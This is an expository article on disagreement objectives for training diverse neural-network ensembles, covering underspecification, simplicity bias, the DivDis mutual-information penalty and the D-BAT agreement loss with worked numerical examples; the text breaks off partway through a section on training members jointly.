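# Disagreement objectives for training diverse ensembles on unlabeled data

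## Why models that fit the same labels must be pushed apart

A disagreement objective is a loss function for training several neural networks on one task. It adds the ordinary training loss, which falls as each network predicts the training labels more accurately, to a penalty that rises as the networks become more similar. Minimizing the sum should produce an ensemble (a set of models for the same task) whose members fit the same labels using different rules. Most of these methods date from 2021 or later. They address a common problem, where a classifier scores well on data like its training data but fails on new data because it learned the wrong rule.

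*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set whose photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animal gets every photograph right, and so does one that responds only to the ground. A labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which rule the labels follow, but the training set has none. Medical data can have the same problem. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can detect the drain and miss the disease in untreated patients.

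### Rules that the labels cannot separate

This situation is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example, an epidemic model, involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a patient stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine the difference but not β and D individually. Two pairs of values can fit the early counts identically but forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

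A second kind of failure looks similar but needs a different fix. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and those marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks. The most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, the intended rule is already among the most accurate, but the pipeline has no basis for choosing it over the others.

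Some terms make this exact. The source data are the labeled inputs that every model must fit. The target data are unlabeled inputs from a different distribution, the one on which the model will have to work. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the functions that a given architecture can represent and $\mathcal{L}_S(f)$ the expected loss of $f$ on the source distribution. The near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathcal{L}_S(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

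for some small $\varepsilon$. Any two functions in this set give almost the same predictions on source data, so no source input, held-out ones included, can tell them apart. The animal classifier and the ground classifier both belong to it.

The set of functions is far too large to search directly. Lee and colleagues shrink it by treating two functions as the same if they give the same label to every target input. With $n$ target inputs and two classes, at most $2^n$ distinct functions remain. This approach requires unlabeled target inputs before training ends, and the functions must disagree on some of them. Yunis (2026) objects in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that developers may not know the test distribution ahead of time. The objection is fair, and it applies to most of the methods here.

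The hardest version of the problem is complete correlation, where two features both predict the source labels perfectly. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a correlation between the candidate concepts of exactly 1 on the source distribution and below 1 on the target distribution. If a few cows in the source data stood on sand, a method could give those photographs extra weight, as many earlier robustness methods do. Under complete correlation, the source data contains no such photographs. Daniels and colleagues care about this case because of goal misgeneralization in AI systems, where training never separates the goal that developers intended from another that happened to coincide with it.

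### Why training keeps choosing the same rule

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others, a tendency called simplicity bias. Because training doesn't choose at random between rules that fit the labels equally well, a few repeated runs may not find both. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. For example, a feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one that needs four.

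Their best-known test joins two small pictures into one image. Images in the first class have a handwritten 0 from the MNIST digit collection above a car from the CIFAR-10 photographs, and images in the second have a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy using the digit, and their outputs hardly changed when the researchers randomized the photograph half. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% on the car-or-truck task by itself, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

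Networks can prefer a simple feature even when relying on it lowers their accuracy. Shah and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which a noisy simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while the complex features could predict all of them. Small fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Without that feature, the same networks reached 100%.

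Would more source data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a recent account from which one can read off an answer. They treat learning as compression, in which the chosen predictor $p$ minimizes

$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathrm{excess}(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathrm{excess}(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that $p$ needs compared with the true label distribution. The idealized learner prefers a complex rule once $N is large enough that its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. In experiments with colored digits, the dataset size at which networks switched features tracked the predicted size closely, with a correlation of 0.976, though the networks switched more gradually than the idealized learner.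 Under complete correlation, however, both rules predict perfectly, so the second term is zero for both at every $N$. The learner then prefers the simpler rule regardless of $N$, and only examples of a new kind can change that.

Yunis trained a small network on the digit-and-photograph task with Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, but the network still didn't learn to use the photographs. He knows of no general solution to simplicity bias.

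### What independent training gives

The easiest way to look for other rules is to train the same network many times with different random seeds, which change its initial weights. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues tested this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), using collages of four image blocks. Each block came from a different dataset and was enough on its own to predict a two-class label. They trained 32 small networks that differed only in seed, then measured accuracy on four test sets. Each test set kept one block informative and randomized the other three, and chance accuracy was 50%.

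| Informative block | Network trained with only this block predictive | Best of 32 seeds, all blocks predictive in training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The right-hand column reports the best of the 32 networks on each block, which favors the ensemble, yet no network learned much outside the digits. The middle column shows that lack of capacity is not the cause. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy on the other three blocks to at most 54.9%. Teney and colleagues expect that varying the architecture, the hyperparameters or the order of the data would do no better. The networks all rely on the digits because every run minimizes the same loss with the same bias, and no term in one network's loss depends on what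 another network has learned.

Lee and colleagues compared independent training with disagreement training on Waterbirds, a benchmark of photographs of water and land birds on water or land backgrounds. They removed every mismatched picture from the source data, so the background always matched the type of bird. They scored methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background comes out lowest. An ordinary two-member ensemble got 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better of two independent members raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither member had learned to recognize the bird well. Two members trained to disagree, followed by the same kind of selection, got 82.4%.

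Changing only the random seed can be enough to produce models that compute different functions, at least where no single feature dominates. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. But they use reseeding only to detect underspecification, and they say it does not exhaustively explore the set of near-optimal models.

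Independent ensembles can also be hard to beat. Yunis trained image networks on ImageNet and tested how well their features transferred to CIFAR-100. The combined features of independently trained networks gave 29.8% accuracy, compared with 25.1% for one network four times as wide. In language modeling, he tried several penalties on similar representations or similar outputs, but none clearly improved on random seeds alone. The ensembles' loss on unfamiliar text was 7.66 to 7.72 with the penalties and 7.68 without. Those penalties used training data and no unlabeled target set, so the result is not direct evidence against objectives that do use one, but independently seeded models are still the baseline that any disagreement objective has to beat.

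Shah and colleagues suggest that both sets of findings can hold because ordinary ensembles gain by pooling several simple, noisy features, such as color and texture, rather than by discovering complex ones such as shape. Even when features are equally easy to learn, separately trained models may not each rely on different ones. On a toy problem with three interchangeable input dimensions, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models each used a roughly equal mix of all three.

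### The common form of the objectives

A disagreement objective supplies the missing dependence between runs. For $K$ members $f_1,\dots,f_K$ it has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(f_1,\dots,f_K)=\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_S(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i<j}P(f_i,f_j)$$

The first sum keeps every member inside the near-optimal set. The penalty $P$ is large when two members are similar, so the second sum pushes them apart within that set. The diversity weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second sum counts relative to the first. If the members are separate networks, setting $\lambda=0$ recovers the independently seeded ensemble. Often the members share a feature extractor and differ only in a small final part, in which case each member is called a head. Losses with a diversity term predate this literature. Yunis points to negative correlation learning, a 1999 method first defined for regression.

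The objectives differ mainly in where they measure similarity between ensemble members. Comparing predictions on the source data helps little, because every member must give the same answers there. One option is to compare predictions on the unlabeled target inputs. The penalty can then push the members' predictions toward statistical independence, reduce their agreement on each input, or require opposite labels on a chosen fraction of the inputs.

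The other option is to compare input gradients, the vectors of derivatives that measure how a model's output changes with each part of its input. Two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes, so this comparison works at the source inputs. Teney and colleagues penalize aligned gradients at the training points and need no target data during training. But a gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed, and target inputs may lie far from the training points.

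After training, a user picks one member based on a few target labels or other evidence, such as which image regions each member uses.

### A two-feature example

A small example makes it possible to compare the objectives by hand. Each input has two binary features, A and B. In the source data A, B and the label are always equal. In the target data they can differ, with these probabilities:

| A | B | Source label | Share of target data | As a photograph |
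|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − r)/2 | cow on grass |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1 − r)/2 | camel on sand |
| 0 | 1 | never occurs | r/2 | cow on sand |
| 1 | 0 | never occurs | r/2 | camel on grass |

The last two rows are the conflict inputs, on which the features imply different labels. Their total share, r, is the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues define it for any number of concepts as the probability that at least two of them disagree on a target input. (Lee and colleagues use the similar term "mix ratio" for a property of the source data.) If r = 0.2, about 100 of 1,000 target photographs show a cow on sand and about 100 show a camel on grass. The correlation between A and B in the target data is 1 − 2r, so the features are independent at r = 0.5 and always conflict at r = 1.

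The source labels determine a rule's answers in the first two rows but not in the other two, so exactly four rules fit the source data perfectly: "predict A", "predict B", "predict 1 only if both are 1" and "predict 1 if either is 1". If the intended feature is A, "predict A" is right on all target data, "predict B" on a fraction 1 − r, and each of the other two on 1 − r/2. The ideal pair of ensemble members is "predict A" and "predict B", because it contains the intended rule whether the intended feature is A or B.

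The disagreement rate, d, is the share of target inputs on which two trained members predict different labels. Unlike the mix rate, r, which is a property of the data, d depends on what the members learned. Two seeds that both learn "predict B" have d = 0 whatever r is, and the ideal pair has d = r. The "both" rule and the "either" rule also give d = r, although neither rule predicts from one feature alone, so d = r does not prove that training found the ideal pair. With real images, d can also exceed r, because a network may respond to some other difference between source and target images and change its prediction even where A and B agree.

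## Mutual-information penalties between heads

In the two-feature example, the ideal pair of rules is "predict A" and "predict B". When half of the target photographs are conflict inputs, knowing the label one rule gives a photograph does not help predict the label the other gives it. Lee and colleagues based their 2022 method, DivDis, on this property. It trains several heads to fit the source labels and penalizes each pair by the mutual information between their predictions on the target data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent.

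The mutual-information penalty targets independence rather than plain disagreement because two heads can give opposite labels on every target input while still using the same features. The penalty rules this out, but independence is not the right goal for every target set, since A and B are themselves independent only at r = 0.5.

### The DivDis objective

A DivDis network has K heads, each a final layer that turns the output of the shared feature extractor, or backbone, into class probabilities. Every training step uses one batch of labeled source inputs and one batch of unlabeled target inputs. On the source batch, each head has the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy. On the target batch, each pair of heads has the penalty

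$$\mathcal{L}_{MI}(f_i,f_j)=D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the label that head $i$ gives a random target input. The joint distribution $p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)$ shows how often each combination of labels occurs, and the marginal $p(\hat y_i)$ shows how often head $i$ gives each label. If the heads were independent, the joint distribution would equal the product of the marginals. The KL divergence, $D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum P\ln(P/Q)$, measures how far the joint distribution is from that product, and it is zero only when they are equal.

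The full loss is

$$\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{xent}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}\mathcal{L}_{MI}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{reg}(f_i)$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the diversity weight. The last term controls how often each head uses each label, for a reason explained below. A training step costs about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one, because the network processes two batches.

The gradient of the whole sum updates the backbone as well as the heads. If the backbone were trained only on source labels, simplicity bias could lead it to discard the more complex feature, and no head could then recover it. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which proposes a rival penalty computed separately for each input, makes this argument against an earlier method that froze the feature extractor before training two heads to disagree.

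### Computing the penalty on a batch

For example, a batch might contain four target photographs, one of each kind. Head 1 classifies them by the ground, and head 2 makes the same predictions less confidently.

| Photograph | Head 1, probability of "camel" | Head 2, probability of "camel" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow on grass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| camel on sand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| cow on sand | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
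| camel on grass | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each photograph, multiply each of head 1's probabilities by each of head 2's. This outer product is a table with four cells. For the cow on sand, the cells are 0.54 (both "camel"), 0.36 (only head 1 "camel"), 0.06 (only head 2 "camel") and 0.04 (both "cow").
2. Average the four tables. The result estimates the joint distribution: 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35.
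3. Average each head's own probabilities to estimate the marginals. Both heads average 0.5 for each label, so every cell of the product table is 0.25.
4. Compute the KL divergence: 2 × 0.35 ln(0.35/0.25) + 2 × 0.15 ln(0.15/0.25) ≈ 0.082.

The outer products have to be averaged across photographs before the comparison. For any single photograph, the outer product already equals the product of the two heads' probabilities, so the divergence would be zero. The penalty measures a relationship between the heads that appears only across photographs.

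If head 2's probabilities on the two conflict inputs change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty falls to 0.029. When they reach 0.1 and 0.9, head 2 has become an animal classifier, all four cells of the joint table equal 0.25, and the penalty is zero.

Now suppose that each head gives one label probability 1 on every input and predicts each label half the time. If the heads are identical, the joint table has 0.5 in each of the two cells where they agree and zero elsewhere, so the penalty is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If they are exact opposites, the two values of 0.5 move to the cells where they disagree, but the penalty is still ln 2 because one head's label still determines the other's. This is the maximum for two-class heads, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either head's labels, which is at most ln 2.

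The penalty also depends on the heads' confidence. Two identical heads that assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two classes have a penalty of only 0.222, so a pair can lower its penalty by making less confident predictions on target inputs while both heads keep the same rule.

The code sets the diagonal and lower half of the K × K grid of head pairs to zero, then averages over the entire grid. For two heads, it therefore returns a quarter of their mutual information, so the published weight of 10 that Lee and colleagues used in most experiments acts like a weight of 2.5. This matters to anyone reusing the published settings.

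### Collapse to a single label

A head that gives every target input the same label also has zero mutual information with any other head, because a constant carries no information. In the two-feature example at r = 1, every target photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The rule "predict 1 if either feature is 1" is right on all the source data but labels all of these photographs as camels, so its penalty is zero. "Predict A" and "predict B" always give opposite labels here and have the maximum penalty. The mutual-information penalty is therefore lower for a pair containing the useless rule than for the ideal pair.

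At lower values of r, none of the four rules gives a constant label. But a real network might tell target images from source images by some other cue, such as the camera, and give all the target images the same label.

The last term of the loss guards against this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg}(f_i)=D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Here $p(y)$ is a prior, a set of label frequencies that the user chooses. Lee and colleagues suggest using the source frequencies if the target set is likely to have similar ones. With a prior of one half for each label, the penalty is 0 for a balanced head, 0.368 for a head that gives 90% of target inputs the same label, and 0.693 for a fully collapsed head.

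The mutual-information term was tested on six tasks with complete correlation, meaning that a second attribute matched the label throughout the source data. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI and four based on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words went with contradiction in the source data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

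| Task (label / matching attribute) | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird / background) | 77.5 ± 4.7% | 82.4 ± 1.9% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction / negation) | 67.6 ± 4.0% | 71.5 ± 2.5% |
| CelebA (open mouth / lipstick) | 85.9 ± 1.0% | 85.6 ± 1.1% |
| CelebA (attractive / smiling) | 69.3 ± 1.9% | 68.5 ± 1.7% |
| CelebA (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 62.0 ± 2.6% | 67.1 ± 1.9% |
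| CelebA (heavy makeup / big lips) | 67.4 ± 1.8% | 73.5 ± 2.6% |

The term added four to six points on four tasks and nothing on the other two. Without it, heads usually did not collapse fully to one label, since a head that did would get 0% on the groups with the other label. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose only from 87.2% to 87.6%, so the gain was mainly in the worst group.

Both versions of DivDis fail on the wavy-hair task. Ordinary training reached 71.9% there, and Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss, reached 83.7%.

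The exact prior seems to matter little. On the standard Waterbirds benchmark, a prior that assigned one class a frequency of only 0.1 still gave close to 80% worst-group accuracy. This suggests that the term works mainly by penalizing collapse and doesn't need accurate label frequencies.

### What the heads learn

Lee and colleagues' simplest test uses points in a square. In the source data, one class fills the upper left quarter and the other fills the lower right, so either a vertical or a horizontal boundary through the center separates them perfectly. Target points cover the whole square, so half of them fall in the other two quarters, where the two boundaries assign different labels. This is the two-feature example at r = 0.5, with the two coordinates as the features.

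Until about the hundredth training step, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, and the two heads had nearly the same boundary, similar to the one that ordinary training finds. Then both losses fell, and the heads separated into a vertical and a horizontal boundary. The early rise is consistent with how mutual information is computed over a batch. Untrained heads give probabilities near one half, which have little mutual information, and it increases as both heads become confident in the same rule. On this task, the penalty therefore separated heads that already fitted the labels, so stopping training once source accuracy was high would have left two heads with nearly the same rule.

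In another version, the researchers added noise to the horizontal coordinate of the source data, so that the vertical boundary misclassified some points and was harder to learn, but one of the heads still found it. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, repeated the noise-free experiment with linear heads and again got both boundaries when half of the target points were conflict inputs.

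The three-dimensional version has three features that each predict the label. For each head, Lee and colleagues computed the correlation between its output and every input dimension, then scaled the three numbers to sum to one. Each head is then a point in a triangle whose corners represent reliance on a single dimension. They trained networks with two, three and five heads. The DivDis heads lay much closer to the corners than independently trained models did.

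In these toy tasks every feature is a single coordinate, so none is much harder to extract than another. Images of digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks are a better test, since ordinary networks ignore the photograph. When the digit and photograph labels were completely correlated in the source data and uncorrelated in the target data, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on the photograph labels, while ordinary training and two robustness methods did no better than chance. A visualization of which pixels affected each head showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph.

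### Estimates from small batches

*Agree to Disagree* objects to the penalty because mutual information is a property of the whole distribution, so computing it requires all or most of the data. By contrast, a loss that compares two heads input by input is a sum over inputs, so a batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of it.

Suppose two confident heads give balanced and independent labels, so their true mutual information is zero. In a random batch of four target inputs, their labels will usually look related by chance, and the estimate averages 0.164, almost a quarter of the maximum. For larger batches of $n$ inputs, the average error is about $1/(2n)$, or 0.008 at 64 inputs. With $C$ classes, it is roughly $(C-1)^2/(2n)$ because the same batch is spread over $C^2$ cells. This approximation fails once there are more cells than inputs.

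The estimation error also favors collapsed or undecided heads. A head that gives every input the same probabilities has an estimated mutual information of exactly zero in every batch, however small, while chance relationships within a batch add to the penalty on confident, varied heads. The effect is slight with two classes and ordinary batch sizes, but it is another reason to keep the term on label frequencies.

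### How many heads can be independent

DivDis can train many heads with little extra computation, but a finite set of inputs allows only a limited number of independent labelings. If the two labels are +1 and −1, a labeling of $n$ inputs is a vector with $n$ entries. The entries of a balanced labeling sum to zero, so it is orthogonal to the vector of all ones. If two balanced labelings are independent, they agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are orthogonal to each other. K such labelings and the all-ones vector are K + 1 mutually orthogonal vectors, which require at least K + 1 inputs. The formula in *On orthogonal arrays attaining Rao's bounds* (1988) for the smallest such orthogonal arrays gives the same minimum when there are two labels.

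By this count, the four kinds of photograph allow three labelings: "predict A", "predict B" and "predict 1 if A and B differ". But the third contradicts the source data because it gives a cow on grass and a camel on sand the same label, so only two heads can fit the source labels and be independent.

The source labels impose a much tighter limit in general. Suppose the heads all give the same label on a share $s$ of the target inputs, because the source data settles the answer there. Add up the K labels, each +1 or −1, for every input. If the heads are balanced and pairwise independent, the square of this sum averages K over the target data. On the settled inputs the square is K², so the average is at least $sK^2$. It follows that $sK^2\le K$, and therefore

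$$K\le\frac{1}{s}$$

When the features conflict on a share r of the target data, $s$ is 1 − r. At r = 0.5, at most two heads can be independent, and ten independent heads would require r of at least 0.9. The same argument holds for any number of equally frequent classes. A network can exceed this limit by responding to other differences between source and target images, but then the differences between its heads no longer come from the features that predict the label.

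Even when the number of heads is within the limit, some heads may not correspond to a single feature. With three independent binary features, the source data determines the labels of a quarter of the target inputs, which allows four heads. Three can use one feature each. The fourth can predict 1 when an odd number of the features are 1, a rule that fits the source labels and is independent of each of the other three heads.

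When the number of heads exceeds the limit, training cannot make every pair independent. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on the two-dimensional task and found that their boundaries spread over the whole range of lines that fit the source data. Two such lines give independent labels only if they are perpendicular, so most of the 190 pairs could not be independent. The researchers count the spread as a success because the heads together covered the possible linear rules.

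On images, extra heads have helped when the data had more features to find. In the collages of four image blocks, going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, although accuracy on object photographs reached only 53.4%. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, which has two main features, Benoit and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4% with two, three, four and five heads. They used the second-best of the pretrained models they had tried, and the extra heads did not raise its accuracy to the best model's level. With 64 heads, performance dropped.

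They also proved that a large, diverse set of labelings can be useless. For $n$ target inputs (where a suitable code of that length exists), they construct $2n-1$ labelings such that any two agree on at most half the inputs, yet none gets more than half of the true labels right. The proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of $2n$ binary strings of length $n$ in which any two differ in at least half their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these differences, so they can choose flips that turn one string into the true labels. The other $2n-1$ strings are the labelings, and each differs from the true labels in at least half its positions. If DivDis finds good heads with K = 2, this must be partly because of the kinds of function its network tends to learn, since the penalty alone doesn't favor good heads.

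Choosing among more heads is a smaller problem. Lee and colleagues show that $2(\ln 2K-\ln\delta)/\Delta^2$ randomly chosen target labels are enough to pick the best of $K$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a fixed gap, going from 2 heads to 64 multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.8. The gap may shrink as heads are added, which would require more labels.

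### Later uses

*Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later used the penalty in a way that doesn't require choosing a head. It addresses semi-supervised learning, where a classifier trains on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. Some of the unlabeled images belong to classes that the labels don't cover. A standard method assigns these outliers to known classes and then trains on the incorrect labels.

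The network has ten extra heads that share a feature extractor. Each head trains on the labeled images and on its own confident predictions for the unlabeled ones, with a mutual-information penalty between every pair of heads. The labels constrain the heads' predictions on images from known classes, so the heads should disagree mainly on outliers. The method measures how much the heads' predictions differ on each unlabeled image and gives images with low agreement less weight in training the main classifier.

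Kong and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They measured open-set accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each known class and on one extra class for everything unknown. On CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes, ten heads without the penalty reached 41.5%. Adding the penalty raised this to 54.9%, and the full method reached 63.3%. On a 30-class part of ImageNet, the three figures were 50.1%, 62.8% and 74.3%. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on the known classes alone by only about one point. They attribute this to keeping the gradient of the diversity loss out of the feature extractor, where they feared it would harm the main classifier. In DivDis, that gradient has to reach the feature extractor, because the aim is to learn a feature that training on the source labels alone would not produce.

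These experiments also bear on the batch-size objection. Each CIFAR batch had 448 unlabeled images, while the joint table for two 50-class heads has 2,500 cells. The penalty still helped, so it can be useful without a precise estimate of mutual information. (The formula in the paper averages a separate divergence for each input. Each of those would be zero, so the code presumably pools the batch first, as DivDis does.)

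The method was sensitive to the diversity weight, and accuracy on the known classes fell as the weight increased. Kong and colleagues explain that the penalty pushes heads to disagree on known classes as well as outliers. About half of the unlabeled images in the 50-class experiment came from known classes, so at most two independent heads could agree on all of those images. The method uses ten heads, so making them independent would require some disagreement on known classes. Gains from extra heads leveled off, which the researchers attribute to some pairs converging to the same function.

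Kong and colleagues also report that the penalty can destabilize training when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10 with five labels per class, their method had an open-set accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 74.8% for the earlier method IOMatch. Sampling error can't easily explain this, because mutual information is easier to estimate with fewer classes. They suspect the cause is their settings, which they had tuned on the 50-class task.

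*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses a different penalty to diversify the heads of networks that flag unfamiliar remote-sensing images. The heads sit on a frozen feature extractor, and the paper argues that cross-entropy alone can lead them to nearly the same function even when their weights differ. To prevent this, its loss rewards agreement on familiar inputs and disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

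Yunis believes that diversity methods for language models still lack a way to isolate structured subsets of the data on which models should differ. When he applied diversity losses only to difficult examples, the models either found the same solutions as random ensembles or picked up spurious correlations. In DivDis, the target set serves as such a subset, and the user has to supply it.

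## Penalties on pairwise agreement, input by input

The mutual-information penalty compares two heads across a whole batch of target inputs. D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training", compares two members on each target input separately, and its penalty is lowest when they give opposite labels on every input. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues proposed D-BAT in *Agree to Disagree*, in the same year as DivDis. The better penalty for a problem depends on the mix rate of its target data.

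### From an error bound to a second member

D-BAT rests on a worst-case argument. Suppose ordinary training has produced a first member $f_1$. Its error on the target data is the share of target inputs on which it and the true labeling function $f^*$ give different labels, which is their disagreement rate $d(f_1,f^*)$. Nobody can measure this rate without target labels. But if $f^*$ fits the source labels, it belongs to the near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$, so

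$$d(f_1,f^*)\le\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}}d(f_1,f)$$

The right-hand side compares only predictions, so unlabeled target inputs are enough to estimate it. D-BAT trains the second member to attain the maximum, so that it fits the source labels and disagrees with the first member as often as possible on the target data.

In the two-feature example, suppose the first member is "predict B". It differs from "predict A" on a share r of the target data, and from the "both" and "either" rules on r/2 each. The bound is therefore r, and the second member should be "predict A". If A is the intended feature, the bound equals the first member's true error. If B is the intended feature, the true error is zero and the bound overestimates it by r.

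Training a second member helps because a user can later choose between the two, though it does not make the first more accurate. The error of "predict B" alone can be as high as r, but the better of the two members is wrong on at most r/2 of the target data, whichever of the four rules is true.

Older theory on adapting models to new domains uses a similar bound, but its maximum also covers functions that do not fit the source labels. A flexible network can disagree with $f_1$ on every target input, so that bound is often 100%. D-BAT's bound is tighter, but it assumes that one function fits both source and target.

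Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turned a similar inequality into a practical estimate of a classifier's target error. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. The bound is the difference between the two disagreement rates, plus the classifier's source error and an allowance for sampling error. In tests on 11 image datasets, excluding classifiers trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, the bound held in every case when the critic was a linear layer on the classifier's features, and in 98.9% of cases when the critic used only the classifier's output scores. However, the bounds were loose, and differed from the true error by an average of 28 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

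Two changes turn the bound into a training objective. D-BAT minimizes a measure of agreement instead of maximizing disagreement, and it replaces the strict requirement to fit the source labels with the ordinary source loss:

$$\min_{f_2}\ \mathcal{L}_S(f_2)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\mathcal{A}_x(f_1,f_2)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the target distribution, $\alpha$ is the diversity weight and $\mathcal{A}_x$ measures agreement on the input $x$.

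### The loss on one input

For two classes, let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that member $i$ gives label $y$ on the input. The agreement loss is

$$\mathcal{A}_x(f_1,f_2)=-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

If one label is drawn at random from each member's probabilities, the sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two labels differ.

| Member 1, probability of label 1 | Member 2, probability of label 1 | Chance that the labels differ | Loss |
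|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.198 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 1.715 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 3.922 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 6.216 |

The loss grows without limit as both members become more confident in the same label, whereas mutual information between two-class heads never exceeds 0.693. One input on which both members give the same label a probability of 0.999 adds as much to the loss as 31 inputs on which one member gives a label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1.

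The logarithm also keeps the gradient from vanishing where the members agree most. When both members predict 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to the second member's output score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is 0.49. If the loss were the probability that the labels match, the slope would be only 0.0097, and training would barely change a confident second member's prediction. When the first member is undecided, at 0.5, the second receives no gradient, because the loss is 0.693 whatever the second predicts.

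If the first member is fully confident in label $y$, the loss reduces to $-\ln(1-p_2(y))$. With two classes, this is the ordinary cross-entropy for the opposite label. Training the second member is then the same as supervised training on source inputs with their true labels and target inputs with the opposite of the first member's predictions. The second member is therefore trained on a wrong label for every target input that the first member classifies correctly.

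### More than two classes

With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues reduce the problem to two. They take the label that one member predicts, group all the others into a single alternative, "not this label", and apply the two-class loss to the grouped probabilities.

Suppose the classes are cow, camel and horse. Member 1 gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and member 2 gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Grouping by member 1's label, "cow", leaves cow probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is −ln(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.386. Grouping by member 2's label, "camel", leaves camel probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, and the loss is 0.416. Both versions performed well in the researchers' experiments. Their algorithm groups by the newest member's label because that takes only one grouping per input, however many earlier members there are.

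The reduction makes the penalty less informative. In a two-class task, disagreeing with the first member leaves the second member only one possible label. In a task where the color of a digit predicts its class, the first member may label a 5 as "1" because it has the color of the 1s. The penalty then only pushes the second member away from "1", and eight of the nine remaining labels are wrong.

### Training one member after another

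The derivation treats the two members alike, which suggests training both at once:

$$\min_{f_1,f_2}\ \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}_S(f_1)+\mathcal{L}_S(f_2)\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\mathcal{A}_x(f_1,f_2)\big]$$

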